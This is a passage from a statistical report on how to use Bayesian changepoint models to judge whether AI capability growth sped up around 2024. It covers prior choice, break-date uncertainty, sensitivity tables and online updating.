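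This is also why a flat prior on δ would not work. Flat priors on the starting level and slope do no harm because both models contain those parameters, so the priors' arbitrary constants cancel. *A Bayesian Joinpoint regression model with an unknown number of break-points* (Martinez-Beneito, García-Donato and Salmerón, 2011) also uses flat priors on the level and slope, but first rewrites the hinge so that its average and overall slope across the series are zero. The starting level and slope then describe the overall trend whether or not the model includes a break. Apart from its scale, the rewritten hinge is the set of distances that S adds up.

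### Averaging over the break date

The Bayes factor of 11 applies only to someone who had picked 8 April 2024 before seeing the scores. Repeating the calculation for other dates, with s still at 7 and σ² at 9.9, gives these results (own calculation):

| Break date | S | Best-fitting slope change | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 0.18 | +4.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 January 2023 | 0.67 | +5.1 | 0.7 |
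| 1 July 2023 | 1.13 | +6.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 January 2024 | 1.66 | +7.2 | 6.2 |
| 8 April 2024 | 1.94 | +7.1 | 11 |
| 1 July 2024 | 1.65 | +7.5 | 7.8 |
| 1 January 2025 | 0.76 | +8.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 April 2025 | 0.42 | +8.8 | 1.2 |

The estimated change is positive at every date. But near the ends of the series, S is small and the Bayes factor stays close to 1, because a hinge there is hard to distinguish from a straight line using these scores.

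If a break is equally likely at every date from mid-2022 to spring 2025, the overall Bayes factor is the average of the Bayes factors for those dates, about 3.4 (own calculation). That would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to 46%, whereas using only the best date would raise it to 73%. The 3.4 is probably too high, since the formula treats the 17 points as independent and they are not.

The same numbers give a probability for each date, assuming there was one break. About 70% of the probability falls in 2024 and about 25% in April to June of that year. A 90% interval runs from roughly February 2023 to December 2024 (own calculation). Reporting a single date discards a lot of uncertainty. *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (Raftery, 1995) makes the general point that reasoning from only one chosen model understates the uncertainty.

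METR's time horizons show how easily the estimated date can change. Epoch AI's fit to that series put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. An independent analyst fitted a hinge to the logarithms of the record horizons and put the break around February or March 2024. The analyst then refitted the hinge a few thousand times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but about one in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023.

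The date of the break affects which causes are plausible. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. That release cannot explain a break in April, although related training methods might have been in use earlier. Reasoning models remain a possible explanation if the break could have come as late as December. The 17 ECI points do not establish whether growth changed before or after the release.

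### The other shapes on the same data

The comparison so far has included only two shapes. The results below add least-squares fits of the other shapes to the same 17 points. The BICs for the line and the single hinge are Epoch AI's, and all other results are this report's own calculations. The two jump models allow only upward jumps.

| Shape | Best fit | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 points a year | 237 | 50.4 |
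| Quadratic | 6.0 points a year at the start, rising to 16.3 at the end | 180 | 48.6 |
| Jump with new slope | 8.0 points a year, then 14.0, with a jump of 3.2 points in May 2024 | 128 | 48.5 |
| Level jump | 8.8 points a year, with a jump of 7.3 points between September and December 2024 | 147 | 48.0 |
| Hinge | 8.3 points a year, then 15.5 from April 2024 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Two hinges | 14.6 points a year to March 2023, none to February 2024, then 16.0 | 87 | 44.8 |

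The difference in BIC between the single hinge and the level jump amounts to a Bayes factor of only about 1.6 in favour of the hinge, which is close to no evidence either way. The jump comes between o1-mini and o1, when reasoning models were arriving. If the jump model is right, reasoning models raised scores once without changing the growth rate, which would be 8.8 points a year at the end of the series rather than the hinge's 15.5. The evidence for the hinge over smooth acceleration is also weak, with a Bayes factor of about 2.3.

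The fit with two hinges casts more doubt on the idea that growth sped up. If level jumps can go down as well as up, the best-fitting one is a drop of 16 points somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A record score can't drop, but this one rose by less than a point in the 50 weeks between those two models, and two hinges can describe that pause without a drop. In the two-hinge fit, growth is barely faster after the pause than before it, and most of the apparent acceleration in April 2024 is a return to the earlier pace.

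This result is weak evidence because the early slope is estimated from five models, four of which came out within 14 weeks of each other, and their 90% intervals are 18 to 33 points wide. The idea of a pause also came from looking at the scores, which BIC does not penalize. BIC is even less trustworthy when searching for two dates than for one.

Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, so the noisy early scores probably don't explain the result. A pause still could. Without those models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are the only frontier points before April 2024, so the slow period is almost entirely the pause. The Bayes factor of 3.4 is evidence that a hinge describes the series better than a straight line, but it is much weaker evidence that AI progress in 2025 was faster than ever before.

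### Models with several breaks

A pause needs two breaks, and a longer series might need more. The number of ways to divide a series doubles with each added point. Seventeen points have 16 gaps, and each gap either contains a break or does not, so there are 65,536 ways to divide the series.

Barry and Hartigan's product partition model (1993) makes this manageable. As Li and colleagues describe it, the model divides the series into non-overlapping blocks, each with its own parameters drawn independently from the same prior. The probability of the data under any division is then the product of the marginal likelihoods of its blocks. A series of 17 points has only 153 possible blocks (own calculation), so the analyst can calculate each block's marginal likelihood once and reuse it in every division that contains that block.

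Fearnhead (2006), in *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems*, shows how to add up all the divisions without listing them. Let P(t, s) be the marginal likelihood of points t to s as a single block. Let Q(t) be the probability of all the points from t to the end, given that a new block starts at t. That block may end at any later point s, or it may run to the last point, n. So Q(t) is the sum of two parts:

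- for every possible s, the prior probability that the next break comes just after s × P(t, s) × Q(s + 1)
- the prior probability of no further break × P(t, n)

The calculation starts from the last point and works backwards. The final result, Q(1), is the marginal likelihood of the whole series, averaged over every number and position of breaks. The analyst can then use the stored values to draw break dates from their exact posterior, starting with the first break, then the second given the first, and so on.

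The older alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possible values by a long random walk. An analyst can stop the walk too early without noticing. When Fearnhead applied the recursions to the dates of 191 British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962, his distribution for the number of breaks differed from the one Green had published in 1995. Green's random walk had been too short, and a rerun 25 times as long gave almost the same answer as Fearnhead's method.

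Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, treats each observation as belonging to a numbered regime that the analyst cannot see. The regime number either stays the same or goes up by one from one observation to the next, and each increase is a changepoint. Chib estimates the regimes and their parameters by MCMC. The analyst has to fix the number of regimes in advance, so analysts usually fit separate models with one, two and three regimes and compare them using Bayes factors.

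Developers release frontier models at irregular intervals, but the basic recursions assume evenly spaced observations. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) extends the approach to irregular spacing and to several series at once. It also examines how errors carry over into the probabilities of the breaks when the analyst can only approximate each block's marginal likelihood.

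None of these recursions applies directly to a hinge, because they require the parameters of each block to be independent, and after a hinge the new line has to start where the old one ended. Fearnhead suggests using the recursions as one step inside an MCMC method when the blocks depend on each other. For a short capability series, it is simpler to have a computer try every possible pair of hinges. With 34 monthly candidate dates, from July 2022 to April 2025, there are only 561 pairs (own calculation).

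Martinez-Beneito and colleagues fitted a model with an unknown number of hinges to breast cancer deaths in the Spanish province of Castellón from 1980 to 2007, a series not much longer than the ECI's. Deaths averaged about 62 a year. They expected at least one change because screening and new treatments arrived during the 1990s. They gave the slope changes a heavy-tailed prior centred on zero, with a width based on unit information, and gave all permitted break dates equal prior probability.

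The probability of exactly one hinge was 51% under the first prior on the number of hinges and 74% under the second, while the probability of none was 2% or 3%. The trend had therefore fairly clearly changed, but the inferred number of changes depended a good deal on the prior. The standard permutation test instead selected a straight line, because its p-value of 0.0136 was just above the 0.0125 threshold. An analyst using that test would have forecast deaths from a trend with no break.

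The Bayesian fit also gave, for each date, the probability that the trend had already changed. Under the first prior, this probability passed 50% at the start of 1994 and 90% at the start of 1998, and reached 95% in 2002. Such a curve suits capability data better than a single break date because it shows how much of the probability of a break depends on the most recent models.

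## Setting the priors on how often breaks occur and how large they are

To give a probability of acceleration, a changepoint model needs one prior on how often the growth rate changes and another on how large the changes are. For the 17 frontier points in the ECI series, plausible choices of these priors give probabilities of a break from 3% to 85% (own calculation). Two analysts can therefore accept the same scores and still disagree about whether AI progress has sped up.

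### How often breaks occur

The hazard is the prior probability that a break occurs in the next unit of time. If breaks come once every L years on average, and the time since the last one makes no difference, the hazard is 1/L per year. Over a short step of Δ years, the chance of no break is about 1 − Δ/L. A period of T years contains T/Δ such steps, and as the steps get shorter the product of their probabilities approaches exp(−T/L). So:

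P(at least one break in T years) = 1 − exp(−T/L)

The ECI series covers about four years. With an average of one break every 80 years, the chance of at least one in that period is 5%. With one every 20 years it is 18%, and with one every 4 years it is 63%. The last figure is below 100% because breaks are not evenly spaced, so some four-year periods contain none.

The hazard of a break should be set per year, not per model release. Ten of the 16 gaps between frontier points come after GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so a constant hazard per release would put 63% of the prior probability for the break date in the last 41% of the period (own calculation). More frequent record-setting releases in those months are not by themselves a reason to expect a change of slope then.

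Many analysts never choose a hazard. They choose a prior on the number of breaks, or let software choose one, and it implies a hazard anyway (own calculation):

| Prior on the number of breaks in the series | Chance of at least one in four years | Equivalent L |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on "no break" and "one break" | 50% | 5.8 years |
| Equal probability for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 breaks | 80% | 2.5 years |
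| Every way of dividing the 17 points equally likely | 99.998% | 0.4 years |

All three priors look neutral. The first is the usual default for converting a Bayes factor into a probability, and it amounts to expecting a break about every six years. The third gives a steady trend almost no probability before any scores are considered.

*Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) shows another drawback of a prior that fixes the number of breaks. If the analyst assumes exactly two breaks, with every position equally likely for the first and every later position equally likely for the second, the prior for the second break is concentrated near the end of the series. With 17 points, half of that prior falls in the last three gaps, after o3-pro in June 2025, and 22% falls in the very last one (own calculation). One or two models with lucky scores can most easily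 be mistaken for a new trend at these positions.

A constant hazard causes the same problem if the analyst fixes the number of breaks. Using the settings from Chib's 1998 paper for the series of British coal-mining disasters, which has 112 annual counts, Koop and Potter calculated that requiring exactly one break puts 76% of the prior probability on the last possible position. The data on the first break were strong enough to overcome this, but in the model with two breaks, the posterior for the second break's date had a large spike at the end of the series. The forecast chance of two or more disasters in the following year was also higher, at above one in three under this prior compared with about one in five under uniform priors.

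Koop and Potter also simulated a series with no break in which each value depended on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.5. When they forced the model to include one break, the estimated coefficient drifted below 0.2 by the end of the series. This kind of prior distorts estimates most at the end of the series, where an analyst of AI progress most needs an accurate growth rate.

Their remedy is to let breaks fall after the end of the data. A model that allows "up to two breaks" can put one or both in the future, so the analyst estimates the number of past breaks instead of assuming it. In one version, the prior spreads a single break evenly over twice the length of the series, which leaves a 50% chance that it hasn't happened yet. An unmodified constant hazard also allows for future breaks, since exp(−T/L) is the chance that no break has happened yet. The analyst can then use the same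 hazard to update the probability as new AI models come out.

The hazard need not be constant. Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, give the time between breaks a Poisson distribution, so that very short periods need not be the most likely. Four years of AI scores contain far too little information to distinguish the two, so the simpler constant hazard is reasonable here.

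The frequency of breaks depends on what counts as one. In their paper on eliciting priors, Koop and Potter allowed up to two breaks in US economic growth since 1947, with unrelated parameters before and after each. They found one break, in the early 1980s, and estimated a 96.5% probability that the second lay outside the data. In *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004), the working-paper version of their Poisson model, they let the volatility of nearly the same series change in small steps, each starting from the last value, and found about 40 separate periods. Small changes are more common than large ones, so an analyst has to choose L and the size prior with the same kind of break in mind.

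### Why the width of the size prior matters

The size prior is usually a normal distribution for the slope change δ, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Making s very large, so as not to rule anything out, biases the decision about whether a change happened towards "no break". A large s is often harmless when estimating a quantity, because the data soon outweigh the prior.

Dennis Lindley described a version of this problem in 1957, and Maurice Bartlett added the part about the prior's width in the same year. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the formula for a simple case. The data provide an estimate that lies z standard errors from zero, and the prior is much wider than the standard error. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then roughly:

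(width of the prior / standard error) × exp(−z²/2)

At z = 3 the second term is 0.011, which is strong evidence against "no effect". But the first term grows without limit as the prior widens. Once the prior is more than 90 times as wide as the standard error, the same estimate favours "no effect", because most of the prior's weight is on effects far too large to fit the data. Sosa and colleagues describe the extreme case of a completely flat prior. The Bayes factor for an effect is then zero whatever the data are, and the probability of no effect goes to one.

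In the ECI series, the Bayes factor for a hinge over a straight line changes with s for the same scores. For a break fixed at 8 April 2024, it is 3.4 with s = 2 points a year, 11 with s = 7, 1.9 with s = 70 and 0.19 with s = 700 (own calculation). It starts to favour the straight line when s passes about 130, or about 40 after averaging over the unknown date.

A prior can also be too narrow. As s shrinks towards zero, the break hypothesis allows only changes too small to notice, so it makes the same predictions as the no-break hypothesis and the Bayes factor goes to 1. A narrow prior also pulls down the estimated size of any change. Based on the scores alone, the growth rate rose by 7.1 points a year in April 2024, with a standard error of 2.3. The posterior estimate is only 3.1 with s = 2, but 6.4 with s = 7 (own calculation). If the scores had shown a rise of 20 points a year with the same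 standard error, the prior with s = 2 would have cut the estimate to 8.6, so an analyst using it could miss more than half of a real, large increase in the growth rate.

The growth rate of AI may never have been exactly constant, but the calculation does not require "no break" to mean a change of exactly zero. Cousins points out that physicists often do believe their null hypothesis very precisely, which is less common in other fields. The calculation gives nearly the same answer if "no effect" covers a small range around zero, provided that range is much narrower than the standard error. For the ECI, "no break" can therefore mean a change in the growth rate of well under 2 points a year, which would hardly matter.

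*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) reviews several ways to test hypotheses while keeping a vague prior. Christian Robert proposed raising the prior odds of an effect as the prior on its size gets wider. This offsets the penalty for a wide prior, but the odds then no longer express anyone's belief about how often breaks happen. Another method uses part of the data to build an informative prior and tests the hypothesis on the rest. This is sound for a long series, but the ECI has too few early frontier points, and they are too uncertain, to spare any. For short capability series, there is no good substitute for deciding how large a slope change is plausible.

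### Choosing the shape

A normal prior centred on zero treats speed-ups and slowdowns as equally likely, which is a fair starting point for someone with no view on the direction. On a record series, however, it gives weight to impossible values. The frontier cannot fall, so if growth was 8.3 points a year before the break, δ cannot be below −8.3. About 12% of the prior lies below that limit with s = 7, and 45% with s = 70 (own calculation).

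A prior on the ratio of the two growth rates avoids this. For example, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio could have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is then about a two-in-three chance that the new growth rate is between half and double the old one. For the ECI, that means a change between −4.2 and +8.3 points a year. The analyst can also use the same prior for an index measured in points and a time horizon measured in doublings. But the simple formula for the Bayes factor no longer applies, so the analyst has to do the averaging numerically.

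An analyst who considers only speed-ups can cut off the negative half of the normal prior and double the rest. With s = 7, this raises the Bayes factor from 3.4 to about 6.6 (own calculation), because nearly all of the ECI evidence points to a rise. The larger Bayes factor is valid only with a prior probability for speed-ups alone, since using the probability of any break would assume that slowdowns never happen. If breaks come once every 20 years and half of them are speed-ups, the prior probability of a speed-up in four years is 9.5%, compared with 18% for a break of either kind. The posterior probability of a speed-up is then 41%, almost the same as the 42% from the two-sided prior.

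Heavy-tailed priors, such as the Cauchy distribution, put most of their weight on modest changes but leave some for very large ones. A normal prior with s = 2 reduced the imaginary rise of 20 points a year to 8.6, but a Cauchy prior with half of its weight within 2 points of zero leaves it at about 19.5 (own calculation). The analyst can therefore expect small changes and still recognise a huge one. The drawback is that medium-sized changes get a somewhat lower probability. For the rise of 7.1 in the ECI, replacing the normal prior with s = 7 by a Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range lowers the evidence for a break by about 30% (own calculation). This is acceptable if the monitoring is meant to detect an intelligence explosion.

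A hierarchical prior lets a model estimate the typical size of a change from earlier changes in the same series. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) assume that the parameters for each period between breaks come from one common distribution, whose centre and spread they estimate. They found six breaks in the US Treasury bill rate between 1947 and 1997. When they forecast the next five years, allowing for new breaks, their typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history without breaks.

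The top level of such a model still needs a prior. When Pesaran and colleagues set one of its values below 0.5, the model allowed too little variation between periods, and all the estimates clustered around the common mean. With values of 1 or more, the results were stable. They could check this because they had seven periods to compare. The ECI series has at most two or three periods, so it provides little information about the spread of slope changes, and estimates from a hierarchical prior would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. One reason to pool benchmarks is that additional series can supply some of the missing breaks.

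The modeller must also choose where to centre the prior for the next slope. The common distribution centres it on the average of all the earlier slopes, while Koop and Potter's model centres it on the most recent one. If the ECI's slope really rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the prior for the slope after another break would be centred at about 12 under the common distribution and about 15.5 under Koop and Potter's model. The latter seems more natural for a technology that builds on its own last generation.

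### How far the conclusion moves

The table below combines three hazards with three widths of a normal prior for the 17 ECI points. The Bayes factors are averages over break dates from mid-2022 to spring 2025, and the percentages are the resulting probabilities that a break occurred (own calculation, using unrounded Bayes factors).

| Average time between breaks | Prior chance of a break in four years | s = 2 (Bayes factor 1.7) | s = 7 (Bayes factor 3.4) | s = 70 (Bayes factor 0.6) |
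|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 5% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| 20 years | 18% | 27% | 43% | 11% |
| 4 years | 63% | 74% | 85% | 49% |

The priors in the s = 70 column are hard to defend. A typical speed-up under them would have moved the frontier from GPT-4's score to Gemini 3 Pro's in about four months, but it actually took 32. The bottom right cell is the hardest to defend because it assumes changes of that size about every four years.

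The prior in the s = 2 column is too narrow for the question people usually ask. Under that prior, the chance that growth at least doubles, even after a break, is about 1 in 60,000 (own calculation). Anthropic's policy threshold is a doubling, so an analyst who uses s = 2 has nearly ruled out reaching it before looking at the data. Combining s = 2 with a break every four years is coherent, since small changes may well be frequent, but the 74% in that cell is then the probability of a change that could be as small as a point or two a year.

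With s = 7, a break has about a 12% chance of at least doubling the growth rate, and changes of a few points are common. That seems a sensible description of what people mean by acceleration. But 7 is also close to the change in the data, which should make a reader suspicious, and it is almost exactly the width that gives the highest Bayes factor. The choice matters less than it might, since the average Bayes factor is about 3.0 with s = 4 and about 2.5 with s = 14 (own calculation). Because 3.4 is roughly the highest Bayes factor that any normal prior centred on zero can give, no such prior can raise a 5% probability of a break above about 15%.

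The most defensible cells are therefore the upper two under s = 7, which give 15% and 43%. Someone who expects a break every ten years would get 63%. A further weakness of the bottom row is that one break every four years gives a 26% chance of two or more in the series, while the Bayes factors in the table compare the straight line with only one hinge.

These figures are probably all a little high. The hazard covers the full four years, but the averages leave out the ends of the series, where the Bayes factor is close to 1. Including the ends lowers the average Bayes factor for s = 7 from 3.4 to about 2.7 and the probability of a break from 43% to 37% (own calculation). The dependence between frontier points would lower the probability further. A recovery from the 2023 pause would also count as a break here.

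### Where the priors can come from

The history of other technologies is the obvious source for these priors. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an update on that project, Katja Grace notes that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in growth rate at least once, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

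Converting the 15 out of 38 trends with a sharp change in growth into a hazard rate requires knowing how long the trends were, and they ranged from about two years to several thousand. If each had covered 100 years, the rate would be one sharp change every 200 years, or a 2% chance in any four-year period (own calculation). Counting by records instead of years gives a much higher rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) found that 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress. About as many trends had such a jump as had a sharp change in growth, so the 1.4% rate can stand in for the rate of sharp changes. Applied to the 16 steps between ECI frontier points, it gives a 20% chance of at least one sharp change, equivalent to one about every 18 years (own calculation).

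So the same history supports anything from L = 18 to L = 200, depending on whether technologies change course per year or per step forward. AI sets records every few months, which favours counting by steps, but the number of steps depends on how many companies release models, and an extra competitor does not obviously make a change of slope more likely. The 20- and 80-year rows fall inside this range, and the 4-year row falls well outside it.

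The sizes of the historical changes are striking. These are the growth rates that AI Impacts gives before and after the change, with the ratios calculated here:

| Trend | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |
| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
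| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

These ratios come only from changes that were sharp enough for someone to notice in a noisy historical record. A trend that sped up by 50% would probably not be on the list. The table therefore supports a prior with heavy tails, but it is a poor guide to the size of a typical change. Basing the prior's width directly on these ratios would make it very wide, since an eightfold rise in the ECI's early slope would add 58 points a year.

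The choice of trends is also a problem, because AI Impacts picked ones that it thought might contain large jumps. It warns that its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* surveyed 50 technologies and classed 12 of them as having big discontinuities. Its author guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of the trends in AI Impacts' collection. The two projects counted different things, but a fourfold gap suggests that selection matters a lot. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The two AI trends in its collection, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had no jump worth ten years of progress.

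Grace found that in 14 of the 15 historical trends with a sharp change in growth, at least one such change came with a jump in level. A pure hinge, where the slope changes without a jump, may therefore be unusual. An analyst who relies on this history should also give some prior probability to a jump followed by a new slope.

A second source is knowledge of what caused a change. Someone who thinks reasoning models changed the growth rate could restrict the break to the three months between the releases of o1-preview (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024). For the ECI, this restriction gives a Bayes factor of about 3.2 with s = 7, slightly below the 3.4 from averaging over break dates spanning nearly three years (own calculation). The scores therefore provide no evidence for this explanation over a break at an unknown time.

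A known cause can raise the prior odds of a break. Suppose an analyst believed in advance that a new training method of this importance had a one in three chance of changing the growth rate. The posterior probability would then be about 62%. It is difficult to set such a prior without hindsight, because developers have introduced many promising methods and people remember the ones that were followed by good scores. To avoid this bias, the analyst would need to list all the methods that looked equally important when they appeared and count how many of them changed a trend.

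The third source is expert judgement. Few people have an opinion about the standard deviation of slope changes, so the analyst can instead ask about something they can picture, such as the chance that growth will at least double at some point in the next four years, and then choose values of L and s that match the answer. Under the middle cell of the table, with L = 20 and s = 7, that chance is only about 2%. Even with a break every four years, it is between 7% and 8% (own calculation). For an expert who says 10%, both priors give acceleration too low a probability.

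Experts in AI, however, have already seen the scores, and many have a stake in the answer. If their prior reflects the run of strong models in 2024 and 2025, multiplying it by a Bayes factor computed from those models' scores counts the evidence twice. It helps to ask them about another period or technology, or to use forecasts they published before the models came out.

### If the priors are arbitrary

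The cells in the sensitivity table run from 3% to 85%, which partly supports the objection that an analyst can get any answer by choosing the prior. Leaving out the prior doesn't solve this, because the alternatives rest on choices that are just as arbitrary and harder for a reader to see. Reporting BIC means using a unit information prior, and reporting the best-fitting hinge means assuming that a break happened.

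One response is to use a reference prior, a conventional choice that isn't tailored to the case. For the ECI, this could be equal odds on a break and no break, with the unit information width of 9.3 points a year. The Bayes factor is then about 3.2 and the probability of a break is about 76% (own calculation). Using a convention keeps analysts from choosing a prior to get the result they want, and it makes results comparable between benchmarks. But equal odds imply a break about every six years, three times the rate that even the generous reading of the AI Impacts data supports, so this prior is not neutral. Results from a reference prior are useful for comparison but should not be the only ones reported.

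It is better to report a range, giving the result for several priors and explaining which are reasonable and why. This only works if the analyst excludes some priors, because a range as wide as 3% to 85% is uninformative. A reader given a range of 15% to 43% can conclude that the scores have made a break clearly more likely than it was, though whether one occurred is still uncertain.

The most useful form for readers who disagree is to run the calculation backwards, which statisticians call reverse-Bayes analysis. The analyst starts from a conclusion and works out the prior that someone would need in order to reach it:

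required prior odds = target posterior odds / Bayes factor

For the ECI data, this gives the following prior probabilities of a break in the four years, with the matching average time between breaks in brackets (own calculation):

| Target probability | s = 7 | s = 2 | s = 7, speed-ups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% (15 years) | 37% (9 years) | 13% (28 years) |
| 80% | 54% (5 years) | 70% (3 years) | 38% (8 years) |
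| 95% | 85% (2 years) | 92% (1.6 years) | 74% (3 years) |

In the last column, the prior probability and the time in brackets refer to speed-ups alone. With s = 7, this evidence makes someone 95% sure of a break only if they expected breaks about every two years from the start. Few people who study technology would expect them that often. Someone who expected a break about every 15 years, which is an ordinary view of a young field, would now think a break more likely than not. A sceptic who expects one every 80 years would need a Bayes factor of about 78 to be 80% sure of one, more than 20 times the factor these scores provide.

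None of this helps if the prior was fitted to the break. Suppose an analyst sees a bend in the series in April 2024, with a rise of 7.1 points a year, and adopts a prior that puts any break at exactly that date and size. The Bayes factor is then 57 instead of 3.4, and with a prior rate of one break every 20 years, the probability of a break goes from 43% to 93% (own calculation). Hardly anyone would do this openly, but milder versions are common: choosing s because it resembles the estimated change, limiting the break to the year where the fit is best, or considering only speed-ups after seeing the line bend upwards. Each choice can be defended separately, but together they can lead to a confident claim based on weak evidence.

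The best way to avoid tailoring the priors to the data is to write them down before looking at the scores. It is too late to do this for the 17 ECI points, because most people who study AI trends have seen some version of that chart. An analyst can still take the priors from a different source and report how much the answer changes when the most convenient prior is replaced. Epoch AI's estimates of a break in April 2024 and growth of about 15.5 points a year since then can also serve as a prior for new data. Those estimates did not use models released since the start of 2026, so the scores of these newer models are a fair test of the estimates.

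## Updating the probability as new models are released

Each new frontier model adds evidence about whether growth has sped up. An analyst could refit the whole series after every release, or update the probability of a change one observation at a time. The steps of the second method show how much a single score can change that probability.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks only the time since the most recent change, which it calls the run length. Parallel work by Fearnhead and Liu, *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, tracks the date of that change, which is equivalent. Both methods assume that a change makes the earlier data irrelevant to forecasting the next value, so the analyst can ignore how the older data divide into segments. With seventeen values, this means considering 17 run lengths rather than 65,536 sets of breaks.

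### One step of the calculation

Let the run length r be the number of values since the most recent change, including the newest one. Before a new value x arrives, the analyst has a probability P(r) for each possible run length. The hazard h is the prior probability of a change between one value and the next.

1. For each run length, use the last r values to predict the next one. This gives a predictive density f_r(x), which measures how well the new value fits that run.
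2. Calculate the growth weights, for the case where the current run continues: weight of r + 1 = P(r) × f_r(x) × (1 − h).
3. Calculate the reset weight, for the case where a new run starts with x: weight of 1 = f₀(x) × h. Here f₀ is the density of a value from a new segment, before any data from that segment.
4. Divide every weight by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Forecast the next value by averaging the predictions of all the run lengths, weighted by their new probabilities and allowing for another change.

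The total in step 4 is the probability density of the new value given all the earlier ones. Multiplying these totals across all the values gives the marginal likelihood of the whole series, which the analyst needs to compute a Bayes factor.

These formulas follow Fearnhead and Liu, who place a possible change just before the new value. Adams and MacKay place it just after, so a run length of zero means that the next value will start a new segment. With a constant hazard, software based on their paper therefore reports the hazard as the probability of a zero run length, whatever the data. The probability that the newest value started a new segment is the probability of run length 1.

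### A worked example

Suppose an analyst measures the growth of AI time horizons once a year and gets 1.7, 1.9, 1.5, 1.8, 3.4 and 3.1 doublings a year. Each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true growth rate in a new segment has a normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

The prior has a precision (one over the variance) of 1, and each measurement has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. After r values in the current run, the prediction for the next value is therefore a normal distribution with:

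mean = (2 + 4 × sum of the r values) / (1 + 4r)

variance = 0.25 + 1 / (1 + 4r)

With a hazard of 0.1, the first four values leave an 85% probability that nothing has changed. The fifth value is 3.4, and the full update looks like this (own calculation):

| Most recent change | Probability before the fifth value | Hazard factor | Predicted value (mean ± SD) | Density at 3.4 | Weight | New probability |
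|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None so far | 0.852 | 0.9 | 1.74 ± 0.56 | 0.00834 | 0.00640 | 0.250 |
| Before the second value | 0.047 | 0.9 | 1.75 ± 0.57 | 0.0111 | 0.00047 | 0.018 |
| Before the third value | 0.047 | 0.9 | 1.69 ± 0.60 | 0.0115 | 0.00048 | 0.019 |
| Before the fourth value | 0.054 | 0.9 | 1.84 ± 0.67 | 0.0398 | 0.00194 | 0.076 |
| Before the fifth value | 1 (all runs together) | 0.1 | 2.00 ± 1.12 | 0.1629 | 0.01629 | 0.637 |
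| Total | | | | | 0.02558 | 1.000 |

A growth rate of 3.4 is about 20 times as probable if a new segment has just started as if the first one has continued. The hazard offsets part of that difference, and the probability of no change falls from 85% to 25%.

The result depends heavily on the hazard. The table below gives the probability that no change has occurred so far (own calculation):

| Value | Growth rate | Hazard 0.1 | Hazard 0.01 |
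|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Sixth | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

After the sixth value, someone who expects growth to change every ten years is nearly convinced that it has, while someone who expects a change every hundred years still thinks it about as likely as not.

The forecasts differ less. For the seventh value, the average prediction is 2.9 doublings a year with a hazard of 0.1 and 2.7 with a hazard of 0.01 (own calculation). The 2.7 is a poor summary, though, because it averages two similarly likely cases with quite different growth rates, near 2.2 if the rate did not change and near 3.1 if it changed before the fifth value.

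The method can forecast the next value, but with a constant hazard it cannot forecast when the next change will come. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) shows that the distribution of the time until the next change then does not depend on the observations. An analyst who wants a warning of future accelerations needs a hazard that varies with the run length, and nobody has enough data on AI progress to estimate one.

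### A recent change and a change at any time

The probability that growth has just changed can fall while the probability that it has changed at all rises. In the example, with a hazard of 0.1, the probability of a change just before the newest value is 64% after the fifth value, and the probability of a change at any time is 75%. After the sixth value, the first probability drops to 5% and the second rises to 94% (own calculation). An alarm that reports only the first would appear to switch off even though the evidence for a change had become convincing.

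A similar problem arises when the date of the change is uncertain. Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* that neighbouring dates then share the probability, so none may reach the threshold for an alarm. They instead add up the probabilities over a window of run lengths. This matters for the ECI series because, even assuming there was a break, only about a quarter of the probability for its date falls in April to June 2024.

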